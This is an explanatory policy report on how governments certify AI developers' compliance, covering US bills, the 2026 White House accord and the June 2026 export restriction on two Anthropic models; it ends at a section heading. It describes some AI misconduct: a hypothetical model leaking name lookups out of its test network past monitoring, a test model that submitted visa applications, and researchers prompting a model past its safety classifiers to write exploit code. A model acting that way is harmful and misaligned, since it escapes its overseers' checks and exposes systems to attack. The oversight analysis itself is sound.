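# Executive certification of AI developers' compliance and its independence from expert analysis

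## What does it mean for a government to certify an AI developer?

In an executive certification, an official of the executive branch, such as a minister, secretary or president, formally states that some condition holds. Legislatures have long required such statements in fields such as foreign aid and arms control. Applied to AI, the condition would concern a developer's conduct, such as whether the company tests its models as it promised or keeps them out of other people's computers. The official seldom has the knowledge to settle that alone, so technical evaluators or intelligence analysts study the evidence and reach a finding. The official then signs a statement that follows the finding closely, loosely or not at all. The certificate's value to an outsider depends largely on how closely it follows the finding.

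### The models and the bodies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers often define frontier models by the computation used to train them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that has not become law, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

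The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department as part of the department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It gets access to the models through agreements with their developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

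The UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government, within its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. It is a research and testing body, not a regulator, and cannot license or ban a model.

The Director of National Intelligence oversees the American intelligence agencies and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the director, Jay Clayton, also heads the Super Intelligence Force, the interagency AI task force that President Trump set up on 4 October 2026 and gave 120 days to submit recommendations.

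### Five acts that people confuse

In a company attestation, an officer signs a statement that the company has done what it said it would do. Nobody outside the company has checked the statement, though it can carry legal risk. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would forbid developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements in the report they publish with each new model, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

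In an audit, an outsider compares a company's conduct with a standard, so the value of the audit depends on the standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would write its own safety framework and then hire a third party to report each year on whether it had "substantially complied" with it. A company with a weak framework could pass, so the bill adds a second review, called an assessment, for the very largest developers. An independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government, would judge at least every six months whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate.

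A technical evaluation examines the model, while an audit examines the company. Evaluators measure what the model can do and under what conditions, and for this purpose developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST. The results don't show whether the developer has kept its promises, though they are easy to misread that way. A developer may keep every promise and still build a model that is very good at hacking, or break several and build a harmless one.

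An executive certification comes from a government official, which distinguishes it from an auditor's signature on a report, even where a statute uses "certify" for both. A determination is closely related: it is an official's formal conclusion that triggers a legal effect, whether or not the law calls it a certification.

A waiver allows an official to go ahead even though a condition is not met, normally with a stated reason. It may have the same practical result as a certification, with the contract continuing and the model being released. But an official who grants a waiver admits the shortfall, rather than denying it as a certifying official does, and has to defend the decision on other grounds.

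### From evidence to public statement

Larkfield, an invented company, has promised the government that no model will reach outside systems during tests. Between July and September, it ran 400 tests of a new model. A department must now say whether Larkfield kept its promise, which it does in five steps: collecting evidence, obtaining an expert finding, judging compliance, making a policy decision, and issuing a public statement.

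The evaluators begin by *collecting evidence*, which here means network logs. Larkfield supplies them for 370 runs; a logging server failed during the other 30. It supplies nothing about its training runs, in which the same model also practised hacking exercises, because it doesn't consider training to be testing. The company has already shaped the answer by choosing what the evaluators would look at, even though nobody has hidden anything.

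In the *expert finding*, which comes next, the evaluators write that the model opened no connection to a computer outside the test network in 370 logged runs. In two of those runs, it sent name lookups (requests to translate a web address into a numerical one) outside the network, which is a known way to smuggle data out. They make no finding on the 30 unlogged runs. They also caution that seeing no escapes in 370 runs is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with an escape rate of nearly one in 120. If the model escaped in a fraction *p* of all runs, the chance of seeing no escape in 370 would be (1 − *p*)^370, which falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 0.8%. At 10,000 tests a year, that rate would mean about 80 escapes. Even this bound assumes that the runs were independent and typical of the rest.

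All of that can be correct and still leave open whether Larkfield kept its promise. The *compliance judgement* depends on what the promise meant. The department has to decide whether a name lookup is a way of "reaching" an outside system, whether exercises during training count as "tests", and whether, for the 30 missing runs, Larkfield must prove that it kept the promise or someone must prove a breach. Engineers can inform these choices, but the network logs do not settle them. Real commitments also leave room for interpretation. According to the summary in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary pact that six companies signed in September 2026, includes controls against "unintended access" to technical systems, and one can argue at length about what a developer intended. If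 the department's lawyers decide that lookups do not count, that training is not testing, and that missing logs prove nothing, then Larkfield has complied.

The *policy decision* is what to do about the finding. Perhaps rural hospitals rely on Larkfield's model to find holes in their software, and cutting them off would do more harm than two stray lookups. That is a good reason to keep the contract, but not to conclude that the lookups never amounted to a breach. An official who wants to keep the contract despite a finding of breach can do so honestly by issuing a waiver, but may be tempted to reread the promise more generously to avoid the finding.

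Finally the department issues its *public statement*: "Larkfield's models did not reach outside systems during tests." The evaluators would recognise the sentence as a descendant of their own. But one model has become "models", the 370 logged runs have become all tests, and the lookups have gone, together with the error bound. A hospital administrator who reads it will believe something that the evaluators never found, though no one along the way told a lie. The sentence also ages badly. If Larkfield retrains the model in October, the certificate describes a system that is no longer in use. (The drafters of the FRONTIER Act saw this difficulty with private reviewers: an IVO would have seven days to send in a supplemental report once it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.)

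Most of the damage in Larkfield's case happens in the third and fifth steps, after the technical work is over, so more testing would not have prevented it. A reader could have caught it by comparing the department's sentence with the evaluators' text, but only if that text is published.

### Three kinds of independence

Independent experts are supposed to guard against this, but "independent" has at least three separate meanings, and an expert can be independent in one sense but not the others.

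An expert's personal independence depends on who appoints, pays and dismisses them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security, whose office would hold much of the government's expertise, so the adviser would owe the job to the official who signs the certification. The bill bars any financial interest between a private auditor and the developer, and any fee that depends on the audit's result. But the developer would still choose the auditor and could presumably choose a different one the next year.

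The independence of the evidence depends on who controls access. Government testing in the United States is weak in this respect. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies can decide when and how to take part. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would be better placed. The developer would have to give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. Such a report would have disclosed Larkfield's 30 missing runs.

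Independence of the voice means the expert may publish or dissent without the official's permission. A tenured professor who tests a model under a strict confidentiality agreement lacks it, despite having plenty of the first kind of independence. The IVO again falls in between. It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the text before officials read it, but the public would get a redacted copy from the developer.

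An episode in December 2026 shows why the voice matters. AI companies had told the US government of discoveries that weakened some encryption. In a joint statement, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA had separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* reported that the NSA's own notice described a "significant threat", and its reporter thought the notice and the joint statement disagreed. Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam told ITPro that the agencies were "answering different questions": whether attackers can break well-implemented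 encryption widely today, and whether they can store today's traffic and break it later. He is probably right, and both statements may well be accurate. But someone who had only the joint statement would not have learned of the second question. A day later, administration officials and the companies jointly repeated the reassuring answer, according to the White House account carried in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

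### Two opposite senses of "separate"

Calling a certification separate from the analysis behind it can be praise or criticism. It may mean that the official cannot edit the analysis, suppress it or order a different result. It may also mean that the official can ignore the analysis and sign whatever policy requires. Both can be true at once, which is not necessarily bad. Officials answer for decisions and ought to be able to overrule their advisers, provided that the advice is preserved in a form others can read.

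The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act leaves the Secretary of Commerce free to ignore expert advice and gives that advice only limited protection. The Secretary could suspend a frontier model on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The finding must be in writing and give its factual basis and principal reasons. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, but the bill states that the Under Secretary's concurrence is not required. A technical assessment must accompany the finding only if the Secretary has already published methods that bear on it, and the Secretary prepares that assessment. The provision on findings does not require anyone to attach the Under Secretary's own view.

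Elsewhere, one agency both tests models and makes the formal determination about them. Under Executive Order 14409, the Director of the NSA consults other officials and uses a classified benchmark, which outsiders cannot see, to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the NSA also administers the benchmark, and calls the agency's lead role "a significant institutional choice". Clayton's two posts raise a similar worry about combining roles, since he oversees the intelligence agencies and also leads the body that recommends AI policy.

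### What the current instruments contain

None of the main federal AI instruments of 2026 has an official certify that a developer kept its safety promises, but other mechanisms serve the same function.

| Instrument | Who concludes what | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA Director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | A determination about a model's capability |
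| CAISI agreements | Evaluators report on a model's capabilities and risks | A technical evaluation |
| White House Accord | Hired auditors and company board committees review the company | An audit and internal review |
| Joint statement on encryption | Three agencies assess a threat | An official assurance |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Auditors and IVOs sign certifications; the Under Secretary licenses IVOs; the Secretary may find an imminent risk | Private certifications, a licence decision and a determination |

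The decisions by which US officials restricted and cleared particular frontier models in 2026 are functional equivalents as well.

An official can only certify compliance with a rule or commitment that someone has written down, and federal policy has relied largely on what the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* calls "voluntary benchmarks and evaluations". The June order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. Ropes & Gray nevertheless expect that its review windows and lists of trusted partners could become requirements in practice. A company that has been through the review might then advertise the fact, and customers might mistake the review for official approval.

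When governments certify anything, they tend to certify those who check AI developers rather than the developers themselves. New California laws create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to find that an applicant is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for assessing models before licensing it as an IVO. The IVO's lead assessor would then certify that each report is accurate and omits nothing material.

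## Who checks that AI companies keep their promises to the White House?

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to President Biden's White House about how they would build and release their most powerful AI models. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but it gave no official the job of certifying that they had met them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House set up no mechanism to monitor compliance or to tell the public what the companies had done.

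The companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. Their other promises were to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models could do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer detection.

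Some of these commitments are easy to check, since a company either runs a bounty programme or doesn't. Others are too vague to check. The companies committed "generally" to "protecting children", for example, and it is hard to say what would count as failing to do so. The scope also changed between versions. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so read literally, it placed no obligations on a company whose next model was less powerful than GPT-4. The September text instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

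Journalists were the first to follow up. On the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. Wang and colleagues report that she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on information sharing and public reporting. She also noted that nobody had yet evaluated the commitments comprehensively.

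### Scoring the companies from their own documents

Wang and colleagues then attempted that evaluation. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the commitments, and applied them to all 16 companies, for 480 judgements in total. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

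The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with four points (13%). The companies did worst on guarding model weights, where eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this promise, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The lower one must be right. Each company could score up to three points, and the paper reports that none of the other five got all three, so together they scored at most ten of the 48 possible points, or 20.8%.

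Rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws had the second-lowest score, 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, which they did through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI).

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public document, so the average doesn't show that companies kept about half their promises. A company could secure its model weights well, tell nobody, and score zero. It might have good reason to keep quiet, since describing its security measures can help a thief, and only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything.

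A point is also weaker evidence than it looks. It means the company published something that satisfied the scorers, who did not use press reports, leaks or outside analysis to check it. They also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct undermined the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The highest average, 92% for watermarking, was raised by companies that make no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Among the eight that do make them, the average was 84%.

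The study is best understood as a careful index of company attestations. It can usefully show that a company has given the public no reason to believe it kept a promise, but it can't establish that the company broke one. For certification, the most relevant result may be that the two scorers initially agreed on only 363 of the 480 items, or 76%. They attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the promises. An official asked to certify performance in 2024 would have faced the same wording, and a minister or president would probably have been waiting for the answer.

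Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had met them, and that companies publish that evidence, perhaps in a report six months after signing.

### The four layers of the 2026 accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence says much more about checking. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it fits on one page and is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had signed in 2023.

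The accord consists mostly of four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal, a partisan outlet, quotes the provisions at length in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

| Layer | Its task | Who receives its reports |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways" | The board committee |
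| Internal checking team | Make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problem | The board committee |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | The board committee |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and see that the company fixes what they find | The accord names nobody |

No government official receives the result at any layer. Larkfield, for example, is an invented company whose model sent name lookups outside its test network. If an outside auditor noticed the lookups, the auditor would tell Larkfield's directors, who would have the engineers close the gap. Everyone would have done what the accord asks, even though the government might never hear of the lookups.

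The auditor might not notice, either. The accord asks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company does the intending. Suppose Larkfield had built its monitoring to catch connections and had never thought about name lookups. The monitoring would then operate exactly as intended while the lookups went through, and the auditor could honestly write a clean report. (What an audit can prove more generally is a large subject, which a later section takes up.)

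The board committee is the strongest part of the design because directors, unlike auditors, can dismiss a chief executive. But even directors who are independent of management owe duties to the company and its shareholders, so they have strong reason to want problems fixed but less reason to want them disclosed.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no timetable for its first two months. On 3 December 2026, members of the Super Intelligence Force met the signatories, and the White House then announced one, CNA reported. By 31 December, each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor. By then, the companies would also announce a process for putting the internal controls in place, which Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) describes as a roadmap with a schedule. By 31 January 2027, they would have minimum internal standards for the controls, and each would "aim to"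 have its board committee meet to review its compliance with the accord.

The company's own directors judge compliance. The announcement doesn't say that any official will declare whether the milestones have been met. Outsiders can check some of them, such as whether a company has announced a roadmap by December 31. They can also check whether it has hired an auditor, provided it names the auditor. But these milestones only cover setting up ways to check companies, so a company could meet all of them even if its model repeatedly broke out of its test network.

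The dates are also in an odd order, because the directors are to review compliance by the same day the minimum standards are due. A committee that meets in mid-January may therefore have no standards to apply, and an auditor hired on 31 December would have had at most a month to look at anything. The first reviews can report little more than that the company has set up its committees and written its plans. If the White House then announces that all six companies have "reviewed their compliance", the statement will be true but easy to misread.

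The December announcement departs slightly from the accord's wording, though probably nobody intended to change the meaning. Under the accord, companies should ensure that models do not enter technical systems in "unintended" ways, but the announcement says "unexpected" ways. If a company knows that its model sometimes escapes during training, another escape would be unintended but not unexpected, and the company's lawyers could argue that the announcement's wording doesn't cover it. The announcement also says the auditor will "monitor model safety", which is a much bigger job than assessing whether controls operate as intended, and customers could take false comfort from it.

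### Who may audit?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. In her example, a firm that helped design a company's controls agrees to assess the company within a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers might take as an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality checks on the assessors' work.

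Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Rules that required accreditation would bring her firm business and exclude some of its competitors, including academics and small testing groups who may know more about frontier models than any accounting-style auditor. She concedes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals bring different skills, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Her interest is a reason to be careful with her proposed remedy, but it doesn't undermine her diagnosis, which anyone can confirm by reading the one-page text. Business Standard has no such stake, and its *US AI accord* likewise notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing.

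The signatories don't seem to have answered Desai directly, but their general statements about the accord amount to "not yet". The text commits them to meet and "establish standards and best practices", and says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. At the December meeting, according to Folha de Pernambuco, the companies stressed the importance of developing standards for auditing their internal controls and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association.

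This reply is fair on timing, because nobody has a settled method for auditing a frontier model and a standard fixed in September 2026 might have been a bad one. It is less convincing on independence, because the companies facing the audits would be coordinating the work on what an audit must contain. In the Forum's favor, its six members took the top six places in Wang and colleagues' scoring, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. But the scoring rewarded publication, and the Forum publishes guidance on meeting voluntary commitments, so the scores may reflect what companies publish more than how they behave. Companies that were already more careful may also have been more likely to join.

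### The Super Intelligence Force

Anything officials learn about the companies' conduct will probably come through the Super Intelligence Force, which has four leaders. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is a vice chair. The other two are Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, and Scott Kupor, who took over the government's personnel office that year.

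*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force held its first official meeting on 15 October 2026 and adopted its charter. It also reports that the meeting started the Force's 120 days, which would therefore end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' boards are due to have reviewed their own compliance. The Force will also commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability".

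The leaders also told the companies to report incidents. They said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael will build a reporting system meant to alert the government early to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

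The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg. That leaves the instruction unclear, because "delayed" implies a deadline, and a company can't know it has missed one until somebody sets it. The officials may have other ways to put pressure on a company that stays silent, and perhaps the warning is enough.

Even with a good reporting system, officials would learn only about failures that the company noticed and chose to report. A quarter with no reported failures could mean that the controls worked, or that nobody was checking the logs. To find out which, officials would need the reports of the internal teams and outside auditors, which go to the board under the accord.

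### An intelligence chief as chair

Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run the Force's working group on the accord. Clayton also oversees the agencies whose analysts study foreign attempts to steal American models and the use of AI in attacks.

The arrangement has considerable advantages. Much of the relevant evidence is already secret, including the benchmark the NSA uses to decide which models are dangerously good at hacking. When a strange program turns up inside a government network, it may be a foreign spy's work or an American company's runaway agent, and somebody has to be able to compare the company's account with the intelligence. The director can do that, can call on every intelligence agency, and has influence with the president. A committee chaired by a commerce official might wait weeks for the clearances. So far, the Force also only collects reports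 and makes recommendations, so it issues no certification that anyone could distort.

The case against Clayton running the accord's working group starts from his job as intelligence director, which is to tell the president what is going on while other people argue about what to do. American law asks that national intelligence be independent of political considerations, and this division of labour helps, because someone with no policy to defend can deliver bad news more easily. Clayton now has a policy to defend. Suppose analysts conclude next spring that one signatory's models keep entering other people's networks and that the accord has made no difference. Their conclusion would go to Clayton. Even if he suppressed nothing, analysts who know what he has been working on might choose a narrower question or softer wording. That would be politicization, the shaping of an expert finding to suit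 a preferred policy, even if nobody had ordered it.

Secrecy makes this worse because intelligence agencies classify their work by habit, often for good reasons. The public would probably see the chair's conclusion without the analysis, so readers couldn't make the comparison between the two that would have exposed the department's sentence about Larkfield.

The double role seems defensible for handling incidents but poorly suited to vouching for companies. Handling an incident requires speed and secret information, and mistakes tend to show up quickly. A statement that six companies are keeping their promises should come from someone with no stake in the answer. No one has asked the Force for such a statement, but if Congress or a reporter ever wants one, the working group is the obvious place to go. It would help if someone outside the intelligence agencies wrote the technical finding first.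 The risk report is a partial precedent, because the science advisers who will write it don't work for Clayton, though they do work for the president.

### The assurance about encryption

On 2 December, three agencies gave an assurance about encryption, which officials and the six signatories repeated at a meeting the next day. The White House said that the meeting had "reiterated the government's assessment". The word "assessment" suggests that a written document exists, which an outsider would want to read.

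No agency appears to have published a technical analysis. Press accounts describe three government documents from 2 December: the joint statement, an NSA press release, and NSA guidance on changing to newer encryption. The joint statement does not name the affected systems or give technical details, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The guidance tells operators of the most sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods, but does not say that anyone has broken or weakened them, as Matishak and Martin report. A US official declined to say which companies had made the disclosures, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story republished by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The public therefore has the agencies' conclusion but doesn't know which system it concerns,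 who found the weakness or how the agencies judged its seriousness.

By contrast, Anthropic published its own result that same week, on 30 November, on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It had first shown the work to the government and to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the panel then posted its view, and the threat remains largely hypothetical for now. Anyone who knows the mathematics can read the claim and the review and disagree with both. But the US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, so none of this helps in judging the government's assurance.

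The assurance is also narrower than it sounds, because it rules out only a threat that is both "immediate and widespread". It leaves open an immediate threat to a few systems, or one that will reach everybody in five years. Readers interpreted the same day's announcements quite differently. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) opened by reporting that the government said AI was getting closer to cracking the encryption on which modern life depends.

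The agencies wrote that they had reached their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", meaning the ones that had made the discoveries. Consulting them was sensible because they understand the work best, but they also have an interest in not being blamed for damaging the internet. The signatories repeated the conclusion the next day without adding new evidence, and some of them may have been repeating a judgement about their own discoveries.

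The agencies had a good reason to withhold the details, which could help attackers before anyone has replaced the weak systems. But they could have said how confident they were, whether their own cryptographers had reproduced the results, and whether anyone had dissented, without revealing the weakness.

The assurance may well be right. The experts in Geller's report say there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, though they still want businesses to upgrade quickly. But outside experts can judge only the evidence they have seen, and the companies disclosed this discovery to the government in private.

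## On what basis did US officials restrict and clear frontier models in 2026?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, then lifted the ban eighteen days later. During the same weeks, officials asked OpenAI to hold back a new model and later allowed its release. These decisions are probably the closest that American officials have come to certifying an AI developer, because each rested on someone's conclusion that a model was too risky to release or safe enough. As with December's assurance about encryption, officials disclosed their conclusions but very little of the analysis.

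### Testing before the summer

By May, CAISI could test unreleased models from five leading developers. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. It had signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and had since renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. NIST said the agreements were for sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements", and its announcement mentions no power to hold a model back. The Commerce Department then removed details of the deal from its website, but The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the programme had ended.

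Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June. According to Cooper and colleagues, Trump had pulled an earlier version at the last minute, with technology executives already at the White House for the signing, and the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30. The order gave agencies 60 days to build the classified benchmark and the voluntary review. The government therefore would have no settled test for deciding which models were dangerous until August, but it made all its decisions on Anthropic in June.

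In early June, officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, so for the rest of the dispute the public could learn its testers' views only from others. Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible", in a letter of 26 June released by Senator Budd's office (2026).

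### Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On the same day, it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable's most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic sets them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who gets slightly past them should still be unable to get anything dangerous.

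According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping to attack these safeguards before the launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, carried by Dawn, 2026). If this single, unnamed and friendly source is right, the government cleared Fable and then stopped it within three days of its launch.

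In between, researchers at Amazon had found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. By prompting the model in a particular way, they got it to point out several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could use one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Fortune (2026), citing two sources familiar with Amazon, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials that had been scheduled to discuss something else. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

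At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to an Axios report summarised by The Decoder, and Cairncross called a meeting of senior White House officials. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent decided to cut off access and that Trump then approved the decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. If these reports are accurate, the White House made the decision and the Commerce Department provided the legal authority for it.

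The two sides disagree about the last few hours before the order. According to The Decoder's summary, officials spent much of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and sent the order only after it refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. Both accounts could be true if officials had discussed the flaw all day without calling it a national security threat. The difference matters because in the first account the government tried persuasion before ordering the withdrawal.

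### The letter of 12 June

Under export rules, the Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, as lawyers call it, saying that it needs a licence for something it could otherwise export freely. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

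The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation covers items that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

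Reporters who saw copies of the letter gave accounts that differ less than they appear to. Bloomberg, in a story carried by News Times (2026), reported that Lutnick did not say why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported that he acted because officials feared that foreign military intelligence might use the models. An "unacceptable risk of diversion" is the condition the regulation sets, so an official who invokes the regulation more or less has to assert that risk. An explanation would also have set out what the model did, who tested it and how a foreign army would obtain it. Anthropic says that the letter contained no such details and that, as of that evening, the government had given it only verbal evidence.

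Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on export rules, calls several parts of the order unprecedented. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. And although the diversion rule concerns particular countries, the letter covered foreigners from all countries. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. Mayer Brown objects mainly to how far the order reached, and thinks the finding of risk "has a factual basis in public record", given what the models can reportedly do.

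On 18 June, four members of the House asked Lutnick for the missing evidence. One was Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month. In their letter, which Representative Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they requested the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the bodies that prepared them. They also asked whether other models on sale had the same ability, whether the department had followed the notice process in the 2018 law, and what would persuade it to lift the controls.

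### What the experts contributed

The technical dispute is about whether Amazon's technique gave attackers anything new. Anthropic says it did not. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried could also write the same demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. If so, withdrawing Fable did not deprive foreign spies of anything.

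Anthropic ran that comparison while its best product was off the market, and it does not explain in its post how it prompted the other models. The prompting could matter a good deal, because a model finds a flaw much more easily when someone points it to the right code. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was wildly disproportionate. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

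The case for worrying starts with Anthropic's own decision that the model was too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. The Center for AI Safety newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if people can easily get past the safeguards, the public version may carry much of the same danger. Anthropic's comparison does not fully answer this, because it concerns the vulnerabilities that Amazon happened to find, while officials may have feared what someone more determined could get out of Fable with the same technique. Anthropic replies that the technique was narrow and reached only routine defensive work. That claim needed testing, but the public accounts describe no government test of the technique between Jassy's call and the order about a day later.

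The NSA would have been an obvious agency to check Amazon's work. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writes that both NSA reviewers and Amazon executives had raised concerns, but gives no source. The other press accounts mention only companies. The NSA may have checked Amazon's findings, found something worse, or played no part.

### Mythos comes back first

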